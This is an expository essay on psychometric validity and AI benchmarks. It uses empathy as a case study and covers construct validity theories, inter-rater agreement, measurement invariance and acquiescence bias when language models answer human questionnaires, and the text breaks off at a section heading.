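# Can benchmarks measure psychological constructs that depend on context and on human judgement?

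## What benchmarks measure, and why empathy differs from arithmetic

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to support a claim about a model. Most current benchmarks test language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. This ability lets them answer questions and hold conversations. Researchers use benchmark scores to help decide which changes to a model count as improvements, so the scores influence what they build next.

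Many benchmarks consist of questions with checkable answers, such as a sum or a fact. Others are presented as measures of empathy, personality, moral judgement or theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). Psychologists have long measured such attributes in people, and their field of psychometrics has standards for deciding whether a test score means what the test's name suggests. The question is whether a benchmark can meet those standards when the right answer changes with the situation and the only answer key is what people agree on.

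### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. It separately examines the claim that the benchmark's makers draw from the result. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems for testing and training language models, released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021).

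The phenomenon in GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one in which a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must give the total, which is 72. The metric is exact match, scored as the percentage of problems on which the model's answer is the same as the stored answer. A model may write out its working at any length. The scoring script in *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) takes the last number in the output, strips commas, dollar signs and a final full stop, and compares the result with the stored answer.

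It is easy to claim more than a benchmark score supports. GSM8K grades only the final number, so a model can score a point with bad reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the correct answer this way. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general. They also point out that scores have fallen when researchers gave models newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in the models' training data.

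GSM8K has an answer key that anyone can check. *VeRA* (2026) reports that two strong models of 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 96.66% and 97.12% of the 1,319 test problems correctly. The models missed 28 problems in common, and the paper treats a shared miss as a sign that the problem itself may be faulty. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 problems from the test set, checked those where a model disagreed with the key, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. Fixing these only required correcting the 11 answers and deleting the 9 questions.

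Human agreement did play a part in building the answer key. One contractor wrote each problem, another solved it, and the problem was included if their answers matched. But their agreement was only evidence that the answer was right. If both had made the same mistake and written 74 for the clips problem, the correct answer would still have been 72, and a third person could have shown this by redoing the arithmetic.

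### One message, two right replies

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same message: "My brother and I haven't spoken since the funeral, and it's his birthday on Saturday." The first has already decided to phone him, dreads it, and wants someone to hear how bad the last few months have been. The second doesn't know whether to phone, write or leave it alone. The right reply is to listen to the first person and advise the second, who still wouldn't know what to do after a reply that only acknowledged how sad the situation is.

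Chatbot users describe this difference. A participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said of people who are venting, "They don't want advice; they just need a place to vent." Another wanted the chatbot to ask what had happened and why before slowly offering suggestions. Asking first is a sensible solution, but its benefit appears only in a later turn, so a test that scores a single reply doesn't measure it.

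Optimal matching theory is the closest psychology comes to a rule for writing the answer key. It holds that support helps more when it is closer to the type the person needs. Liu, Kornfield and colleagues (2017) review the evidence in *When support is needed* and find it mixed. In one experiment, people who disclosed feelings to their spouse were more satisfied when the spouse responded with comfort. In a breast cancer forum, women who asked questions preferred information, but women who disclosed emotions were equally satisfied with information or comfort. In a third study, participants who wrote about their emotions benefited from replies that encouraged them to see events differently, but not from emotional support. In Liu and colleagues' own data, from a forum for people with alcohol problems, members expressed more gratitude for emotional support regardless of how they had asked. A benchmark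 designer who marked "comfort" as correct for every emotional message would be scoring answers by a disputed theory.

A construct is an attribute that testers infer from behaviour because nobody can observe it directly. Empathy and mathematical reasoning are both constructs, so being a construct does not distinguish them. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, use the term for systematic patterns in a language model's responses, without assuming that any inner feeling lies behind them.

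A construct is context-dependent if the right way to express it changes with the person, the situation or the history of the exchange. The message about the brother is a clear example, because the same words need different replies in different contexts. GSM8K's editors discard questions as defective if the answer depends on unstated information. Such questions are normal in emotional support, so discarding them would remove most of what the test is meant to measure.

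An intersubjective judgement has no independent answer key, so its standard is what suitably placed people agree on. Philosophers discussed this idea long before computer scientists did. David Hume held that beauty is a feeling in the observer, but that some verdicts on art are still better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* sets out competing readings of his standard of taste. On the usual reading, the standard is the "joint verdict" of true critics: people of good sense and delicate feeling who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves of prejudice. This proposal has long faced two objections. If we pick the critics by whether they admire the best art, the definition is circular, and if we pick them by their qualities, somebody has to judge those qualities. Hume also allowed that qualified critics may differ blamelessly because of temperament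 or the customs of their country, so even an ideal panel may not agree.

### Two difficulties that come apart

Context dependence and the lack of an independent answer key are separate problems, and a benchmark designer can face either one alone. Because they often occur together, it is easy to mistake them for a single problem called "subjectivity".

Recognising what a particular writer feels depends mainly on context. "I finally left my job" may come from someone relieved or someone frightened. The writer knows which, or at least knows better than anyone else. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) therefore has models predict a masked emotion word and compares the prediction with the emotion the writer disclosed. Its strictest metric is exact match, as in GSM8K, and a looser one gives credit for a different word that belongs to the same basic emotions. Writers can mislabel their own feelings, so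 the answer key is imperfect, but it does not depend on a panel's opinion.

The literary merit of a poem is hard to benchmark mainly because it depends on human judgement. There is no fact beyond the verdicts of good readers against which to check those verdicts. Context is less of a problem, because a sonnet's merit does not change with who asks about it, and a test could show every judge the complete text.

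Measuring empathy in a supportive conversation depends on both context and human judgement. The right reply depends on who is asking, and even if we knew everything about that person, we couldn't calculate the answer. People have to judge, and the result depends a good deal on who they are. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, generated nearly 9,000 replies to posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, telling the model sometimes to answer as a friend and sometimes as a therapist. They looked for behaviours such as endorsement, meaning that the reply sides with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame. The friend replies contained more endorsement than the therapist replies. Ordinary raters found the two about equally helpful, and their majority vote identified only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had found.

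If the ordinary raters resemble the users, it is fair to give their opinion more weight on whether a reply is pleasant to receive. The argument is weaker for whether a reply is feeding a grievance, which a reader can easily miss when the tone is warm. The definition depends on the phrase "suitably placed", so a benchmark needs to specify who qualifies and for which judgement.

### Reliability and validity

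Psychometrics requires scores to be reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which a score would repeat with other raters, items or occasions. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of the score. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated and validity as whether it is correct.

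An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A benchmark scores empathy by counting reassuring phrases, such as "that sounds hard", in a model's replies to a fixed set of messages. The designers run it on four models on Monday and again on Friday. They also ask 100 users of each model whether the reply gave them what they needed.

| Model | Phrases, Monday | Phrases, Friday | Users whose need the reply met |
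|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 65 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 45 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 55 |

The usual measure of how closely two columns move together is the correlation coefficient,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Between Monday and Friday it is exactly 1, so the score repeats perfectly. Between the phrase count and the users' answers, the top of the fraction is (3)(5) + (1)(−15) + (−1)(15) + (−3)(−5) = 0, and the correlation is 0. The benchmark puts A first and C third, while users were best served by C. Nothing is wrong with the count as a count of phrases. The fault lies in calling it empathy, and this is why validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and never to the test by itself.

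In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 Portuguese-language student essays at least three times each. Averaging a model's repeated marks made them more stable but did not bring them closer to the human marks. Models whose marks correlated about equally well with the human marks differed in severity by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, not validity. Harvey and colleagues warn that raters can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way. This warning applies even to intersubjective judgements, where agreement is supposed to be the standard, because that standard depends on who is judging. Ten people who cannot see what the user needed may agree completely, but their agreement does not establish whether the reply met that need.

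Evidence for validity comes in several kinds:

- Content validity: the items cover every important aspect of the construct, which an empathy test made up only of bereavements would not.
- Convergent validity: scores rise and fall with other sound measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: scores do not follow things that the construct excludes, such as the length of a reply.
- Criterion validity: scores predict an outside measure, the criterion, such as observed behaviour.
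- Ecological validity: the test resembles the conditions in which people actually use the model.

### Trait, output and effect

"This model is empathetic" can mean at least three things. It can ascribe a trait to the model, which is a lasting tendency across situations. It can also describe the quality of the model's replies, or their effect on the person who reads them.

*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) tests something close to the first meaning. It gave models a test of inferring emotions from described situations, on which GPT-4o scored above the typical human level, and self-report questionnaires like those that ask people how strongly they feel with others. *HEART* (2026) uses the second meaning and compares the replies of humans and models in emotional-support dialogues. The models relied on a narrow set of responses, chiefly reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while human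 supporters varied their approach more. Raters still sometimes found the models more empathic, which *HEART* attributes partly to their fluent and even tone. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* that existing benchmarks neglect the third meaning, because most evaluation measures what a system can do and much less of it measures what the interaction does to the user.

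Evidence for one of these claims transfers poorly to the others. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found no relationship between how empathetic participants said they were and how empathically they wrote, as scored by language models. If the questionnaire doesn't predict how people write, even though psychologists designed it for people, we have little reason to assume that it predicts how a chatbot writes. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared outside ratings of conversations with how understood and cared for the people seeking support said they had felt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement with the support seekers was typically 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for trained experts. The support seekers mostly used the top of the rating scale,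 so their reports may be generous. Even so, an expert's rating of a reply is a poor guide to how its recipient felt.

Feeling understood at the end of a conversation is only its most immediate effect. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner. Only those who had wanted the AI rated its support as better than a human's. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted participants' preferences towards AI and away from other people, but only when the conversations turned personal. That shift built up over weeks, so it would not have shown up in a rating of any single reply.

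## How a score becomes evidence about a construct

Users' answers showed the flaw in the phrase-counting benchmark, but claims about empathy are rarely so easy to check. Recipients and clinicians may judge the same chatbot differently, and a month-long study may produce a third result. None of these is obviously the one a benchmark should match. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of traits such as anxiety. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. It introduced the term "construct validity" for cases where no single outside measure is good enough to serve as the criterion.

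Psychologists have since given three main accounts of what makes such a test valid. In the first, validity depends on a theory of the construct. In the second, it depends on the argument for using the score in a particular way, and in the third, on what causes the score. An empathy benchmark could meet the requirements of one account and fail those of the other two.

### A network of predictions

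Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, hold that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They call the whole set of laws a nomological network. Some of these laws, which may be statistical, connect constructs with each other, and at least some must connect constructs with things people can observe. To validate a test, researchers suppose that it measures the construct, derive predictions from the network and check whether the data match them.

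In their invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results favour anxiety over ambition, although no single correlation could have settled the question.

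The designers of an empathy benchmark would have to write down a similar network. Suppose they define empathy as fitting a reply to what a particular person needs. Models with higher scores should then leave more recipients feeling understood, and should ask a question more often when a message is ambiguous, like the one about the brother's birthday. Moving a good reply into a conversation with someone else should lower its score. The length of a reply should have little effect on its score.

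When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study was a poor test of the prediction. Designers may revise the network, but they must then test the revised version on new data, because it was changed to fit the old results.

Cronbach and Meehl doubt that a single number can usually express construct validity, but they show how correlations can set limits on it. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose an empathy benchmark correlates 0.5 with reply length, which is irrelevant to empathy as the designers define it. Then at least 25% of the repeatable variation in scores does not reflect empathy, so at most 75% does. If the benchmark also correlates 0.6 with recipients' reports of feeling understood, the share that reflects empathy seems to be at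 least about 36%. This lower limit is tentative, because recipients may simply like long replies.

The 1955 paper even discusses empathy tests. Many researchers at the time defined empathy as the ability to predict how a briefly observed stranger would fill in a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl cite a mathematical analysis showing that the scores depended partly on habits that judges brought to everyone they met. A simplified version takes $t_j$ as the answer person $j$ gives, $g_j$ as the judge's guess, and the average squared error as the score:

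$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (g_j-t_j)^2 = (\bar g-\bar t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j\big[(g_j-\bar g)-(t_j-\bar t)\big]^2$$

Only the last term depends on telling people apart. Suppose four strangers answer 3, 4, 4 and 5. A judge who guesses 4 for everyone, without looking at them, has an average error of 0.5. A second judge sees exactly how the four differ but guesses one point too low for each, giving 2, 3, 3 and 4, and has an average error of 1. The first judge therefore gets the better empathy score. A benchmark that rewards replies most people would like has the same weakness, because a model can score well by using the same warm formula in every reply.

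People can also come to trust a test more than the judgements that first supported it. They originally checked thermometers against how hot things felt, and later trusted the thermometer more because its readings were more regular and physics explained them. Psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers, but by 1955 they would have believed a child's IQ score of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid. An empathy benchmark could correct some judgements. It might show that a particular panel overlooks replies that feed a grievance. But it could not justify rejecting the judgement of every suitably placed judge, because, unlike a thermometer, it has nothing beyond those judgements to measure.

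### From a score to a decision

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane, both specialists in educational testing, shifted attention from the construct to what people do with scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes this account's central question as whether evidence and assumptions justify the inferences people draw from a score. The consequences of using the score also count.

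Suppose a bereavement charity picks the chatbot with the highest empathy score for its night-time service. That choice rests on a chain of four inferences. The marks have to reflect the quality of the replies in the test, and those replies have to represent how the model would answer other messages of the same kind. Good single replies then have to carry over to long conversations with grieving people at night. Finally, choosing by this score has to do more good than harm. A benchmark with excellent evidence for the early steps and none for the later ones could support a comparison of written replies but not the charity's decision.

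The last step would use evidence that most benchmark designers never collect. If developers train their models to score well, and raters reward replies that take the user's side, the benchmark could make chatbots worse at helping people in a quarrel. On Messick's account, this counts against using the score as a training target, even if repeated tests give exactly the same score.

Critics object that validity then covers too much. If the charity's chatbot does harm because nobody is on call for emergencies, it seems odd to blame the measurement. Freiesleben objects instead that the account offers little help in working out what empathy is. Freiesleben also notes that Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them.

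### A cause behind the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define validity much more simply. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A bathroom scale meets this definition because a heavier person compresses the spring further, and nobody needs to know how weight correlates with diet or income. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how the attribute produces the score, not how it relates to other attributes.

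Hood's *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (2009) contrasts Messick, who treats validity as a property of the inferences people draw, with Borsboom and colleagues, who treat it as a property of the instrument. Cronbach and Meehl are closer to Messick here, since they say one validates a principle for making inferences, not a test.

On the causal account, researchers who claim that a model has empathy as a trait would need to find a mechanism inside the model that produces empathic replies across many kinds of conversation, then alter that mechanism and check whether the scores change accordingly. Freiesleben doubts they can do this yet. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, has mainly found mechanisms for narrow concepts and tasks, such as a particular city or landmark, or addition.

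A claim about only the quality of replies is easier to support. Researchers can write two replies that match in length and warmth, one of which asks what the person wants to do about the birthday, and see whether raters or an automatic scorer give them different marks. If the marks depend on warmth but not on whether the reply asks that question, then responsiveness isn't what drives the score, whatever the score correlates with. This experiment doesn't require any assumptions about the model's inner life. It also suits judgements that are correct only because people agree on them, since the features of a reply can still cause those judgements.

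### Does the network account suit language models?

Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, argues that the network account suits language models best. Borsboom's account requires researchers to show that a capability exists inside a model, while Messick's and Kane's leaves the capability's meaning too vague. A network gives a word such as "reasoning" a definite meaning through its relations to other capabilities and to observable tasks. Language models are also convenient subjects because a researcher can run dozens of benchmarks on the same model, whereas psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

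Freiesleben's worked example is reasoning. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted account of human mental abilities, arranges them in three levels: narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory, and a general factor at the top. A researcher adopts this theory before writing any test items. The researcher then builds benchmarks for the narrow tasks and checks whether the items represent the task, whether two benchmarks for the same task agree, and whether the scores predict real outcomes. Finally, the researcher combines the task scores into capability scores and checks how they correlate across models. Reasoning should rise with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. If the data don't fit the theory, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature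 than the theory.

That advice depends on a mature theory, and empathy doesn't have one of comparable standing. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it doesn't. They conclude that public validation is impossible unless a test's users accept substantially the same network. The same dispute can arise over empathy. If a benchmark gives high marks to replies that take the user's side, someone who thinks of empathy as warmth and solidarity will be pleased, but someone who thinks of it as understanding what the user needs may see those marks as a fault.

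Researchers can disagree about what even a familiar psychological word means. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* reports that researchers have developed more than 280 scales for the severity of depression, and that the common ones overlap little in content. In the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom remarks that psychology's supposed networks of laws are closer to "nomological sketchwork", too vague to determine what a term means.

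Freiesleben replies that this is a fault of psychological practice, and that researchers can build richer networks for language models. He suggests adding relations extracted from how words occur together in text, or learned directly from data. Neither would settle the dispute about empathy. Patterns in text reflect how people talk about empathy, including how they disagree about it. A network learned from benchmark scores will agree with the scores it came from, so it would need to be tested on new data before it counted as evidence. Testing more models on more tasks gives better estimates of the correlations, but someone still has to decide which correlations empathy should have.

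The network account can also be used more modestly. Cronbach and Meehl accept that an incomplete network still gives a construct some meaning, and Freiesleben's procedure validates a benchmark only relative to the network its designers chose. Designers can therefore state one definition of empathy and test it, while others do the same with a rival definition. Some predictions will follow from both definitions. Almost anyone who thinks that empathy involves attention to a particular person should expect a reply to score lower when it is sent to the wrong person, so failing this test would count against a benchmark under either definition.

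*Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes that researchers replace nomological networks with pragmatic theories, judged by how well they explain. Messick's and Kane's approach is more practical for the bereavement charity, which can find out whether callers feel less alone the next day without first settling what empathy is. A developer needs a nomological network, however, to claim that a model is empathetic in general and expect readers to draw conclusions about situations that nobody has tested.

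### What developers and users of tests owe

The committee's rules appeared in the 1950s as the *Technical Recommendations*. A test's manual was to report whatever would help users work out which attributes produced the scores. Cronbach and Meehl add that developers should make clear what interpretation they propose, what evidence they have for it, and how well they think that evidence supports it. They warn against offering "a finespun network of rationalizations" in place of data.

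The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Psychological Association, the American Educational Research Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, succeeded those rules. The 2014 edition follows Messick in treating validity as support for interpreting scores in a particular way for a particular use. It asks developers to say who the test is for, what it measures and how people should use the scores, and to give evidence for each intended interpretation. That evidence can come from the test's content, from how test-takers arrive at their answers, from relations among the items or with other measures, and from the consequences of testing. Developers should warn users about likely interpretations that lack support. If scoring involves judgement, they should also report how consistently the raters score.

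Users who want to apply a score in a way that the developer has not validated must justify the new use, with new evidence if necessary. For an empathy benchmark, these users include the charity that relies on the score and a company that prints it in a product announcement. If the research team that released the benchmark claimed only that it compares short written replies, the company needs its own evidence before it says that its chatbot understands people.

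### What benchmark makers do

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark papers give this kind of support. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening the titles and abstracts with the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined the 522 and kept 445. Each paper was coded in full by one reviewer, and a random 46 were independently coded by a second reviewer to measure agreement.

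The table gives some of the findings with the agreement on each question. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, so guessing would produce a kappa of 0.

| What the reviewers recorded | Share of papers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| Uses a contested definition (of papers with a definition) | 47.8% | 0.317 |
| Scores by exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% | 0.512 |
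| Compares models with humans | 32.4% | 0.610 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |
| Offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |

Across all 30 categorical questions the mean kappa was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. Agreement was high on factual matters, such as whether a benchmark was publicly available, and much lower on several questions that matter most for validity. On whether a paper defined its phenomenon at all, two reviewers gave the same answer 53.66% of the time. With two possible answers the formula is

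$$\kappa = \frac{0.5366-0.5}{1-0.5} \approx 0.073$$

so they did little better than two people tossing coins. Two reviewers who each said yes at random to 78% of papers would have agreed on about 66%. The sample is small, but the figure of 78.2% deserves little weight. The figure for contested definitions is shaky as well. The appendix lists 225 papers with contested definitions and 203 with widely agreed ones, which would make the contested ones a slight majority.

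Bean and colleagues ran into the problem they were studying, because their own work also relied on intersubjective judgements. Even with a written codebook, experts often could not agree on whether a definition was present. But the paper reports the level of agreement for each question, so readers can see which findings to trust.

Among the 53.4% of papers that offered evidence of validity, some used real-world tasks, which is a substantive reason to trust the result, but others offered only the suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. Cronbach and Meehl would not have accepted that suggestion as evidence. Only 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

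Exact matching suits arithmetic, but using it to score empathy requires an answer key that assumes a disputed theory of empathy. Far fewer papers used methods that allow for judgement, with 17.1% using a language model as a judge at least in part and 13.0% using human ratings. Because so few papers report uncertainty, readers often cannot tell whether a difference between two models would hold with other items or raters.

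Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. An empathy benchmark could follow them like this:

1. Define the phenomenon. Say whether "empathy" covers recognising a feeling, responding to it or both, and score the parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. A model shouldn't lose marks because it put its answer in the wrong format.
3. Build a representative set of items. Messages from one online forum will mostly show how people write on that forum.
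4. Acknowledge the limits of reused material, and report how scores on the new version compare with the old.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when test items get into a model's training data. Keep some conversations private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, describe the raters, and choose a metric that preserves real differences of opinion.
7. Analyse the errors. If low-scoring replies are mostly short ones, the benchmark may be measuring length.
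8. Justify the benchmark's validity by explaining each choice from the definition to the final claim.

The sixth recommendation matters most for judgements without an answer key. Its checklist recommends that designers avoid exact matching and single summary values for subjective labels, but exact matching is the most common method in the field. The checklist is less helpful on definitions, because a team could give the precise definition it recommends and still define empathy in a way that few people would recognise.

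### Psychology's own record

A sceptical engineer might ask why benchmark designers should follow psychology's standards when psychologists often don't. There is good evidence for this complaint. *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology* (Hussey and Hughes, 2020) used 144,496 experimental sessions to examine 15 questionnaires containing 26 separate scales. A popular account of the study, *Of fifteen widely used psychological measures put through four separate validity tests* (Lagidze, 2026), reported that only one measure passed all four tests.

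Most researchers check only internal consistency, which is whether the items in a scale rise and fall together. Of the scales Hussey and Hughes tested, 88% passed that check. They added three more: whether people scored similarly when retested, whether the items grouped together as the scoring assumed, and whether the scale worked the same way for different groups (measurement invariance). Only one scale in 26 (4%) did well on all four. Scales were also more likely to fail the checks that researchers seldom report.

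The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputed the result in *Hidden invalidity of personality measures* (Replication Index, 2019), a reply to the version then in press. Personality questionnaires often include reversed items so that someone who agrees with everything doesn't get an extreme score. Hussey and Hughes fitted a statistical model that didn't account for this habit of agreeing, which Schimmack argues made a sensible precaution look like a defect. In their supplement, the Big Five personality scales also passed 17 of 20 detailed comparisons across age and gender, although the basic model had fitted poorly in every group. Schimmack fitted a fuller model to answers from about 160,000 people and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 between the simple scale scores and the traits in the model.

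These objections make the 4% figure less reliable as a judgement of the Big Five. But they don't show that the questionnaires predict how people act, since the traits in Schimmack's model came from the same kind of self-report. Schimmack himself recommends further work with observed behaviour and other people's ratings. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, he also argues that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Borsboom (2006) had found that serious statistical modelling of tests was rare throughout psychology.

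The engineer's objection therefore holds against the common shortcut of giving a language model a well-known questionnaire and relying on the questionnaire's reputation. But it doesn't undermine the standards themselves, which Hussey and Hughes used to find the weak scales and Schimmack used to challenge their method. Cronbach and Meehl require evidence that a test is valid, and a scale validated for people still needs that evidence for language models.

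## Whether human questionnaires keep their meaning for language models

Questionnaires are the easiest psychological tests to give a language model. The model rates statements such as "I worry about things" from 1 to 5, and a scoring key turns its ratings into a profile. Researchers have produced profiles of models' personality, values, risk-taking and empathy this way. But the scoring keys came from studies of people, so the scores may not mean the same thing for a model.

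### Calibrating a questionnaire on people

The makers of a personality inventory start with a theory of the traits they want to measure. The Big Five theory, for example, describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). The makers write statements that people high or low in each trait should endorse, then collect answers from a sample of the intended population. They use factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlations among the answers to many items with a few underlying variables. They then drop or rewrite the items that don't fit and repeat the process.

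Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the relation between an answer and a trait as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the answer to item $i$ and $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the trait. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, and the error $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects the answer. A questionnaire's makers estimate the loadings and intercepts from a particular population, and these may differ in another.

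One item in the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item questionnaire, is about whether respondents are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, it had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. Sühr and colleagues gave the inventory to GPT-4 100 times and got a loading of 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. They had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each one every time.

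This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the 100 runs came from one model and differed only through randomness in its text generation. Even a good personality test might not show its usual structure if one person took it 100 times. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a single model as a population is disputable. Other studies treat each model as one respondent, which is closer to how psychologists test people.

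### Three levels of invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to its construct in the same way in two populations. A person and a model with the same level of a trait then have the same chance of giving each answer. Researchers usually check for invariance in three steps, each of which adds a requirement.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
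|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The general structure, but not the scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

Comparing people's average scores with models' requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. In an invented example, the item "I comfort people who are upset" has a loading of 0.8 for both groups, but an intercept of 1 for people and 2 for models, perhaps because developers train models to sound supportive. A person whose level of caring is 2.5 would answer 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3 on average, while a model with the same level would answer 4. Researchers could still study whether more caring models also ask more questions, since the loadings match, but they couldn't conclude from the higher scores that models are more caring than people.

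Psychologists run these tests when they translate a questionnaire. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) describes a Chinese version of an English scale that measures how empathetic a technology seems to people. On a common index of fit, where 1 is best, the configural model scored 0.974, the metric model 0.971 and the scalar model 0.964. *AI adoption and student success among EFL learners* uses a widely cited rule that allows this index to drop by up to 0.010 from one model to the next. By that rule, the Chinese and English averages are comparable, although another index of fit fell slightly outside its recommended limit.

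Exact invariance is rare even among people. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which soldiers answered questions about post-traumatic stress before and after serving in Afghanistan or Iraq. The relation between their symptoms and their answers had changed so much that the two sets of scores were virtually impossible to compare.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which three language models' answers to the Big Five Inventory-2 did not even group into the five traits. The factor model derived from human answers fitted them badly, even where internal consistency looked good. The language models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, with a bias of up to 1.5 points.

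### Agreeing with opposite statements

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect in people is around 10%. Personality questionnaires guard against it by combining forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

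Let $f$ be the answer to the forward item, $r$ the answer to the reverse item, and 3 the middle of the scale. The trait and the bias are then estimated as

$$\hat\theta = 3 + \frac{f-r}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{f+r}{2} - 3$$

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Calm | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agrees with both | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
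| Disagrees with both | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

A respondent who agrees both that they worry a lot and that they stay calm gets an average score for neuroticism, but that score may only reflect a tendency to agree. One such pair isn't conclusive, because someone can worry a lot and still stay calm, but an inventory has dozens of items of each kind, and agreeing with nearly all of them is stronger evidence. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on the Big Five lie close to the midpoint of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample, so a model that always picks the same number can appear typically human. If the questionnaire had contained only items about worrying, a model that always picked 5 would have scored 5 and appeared extremely neurotic.

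### Response bias in 56 models

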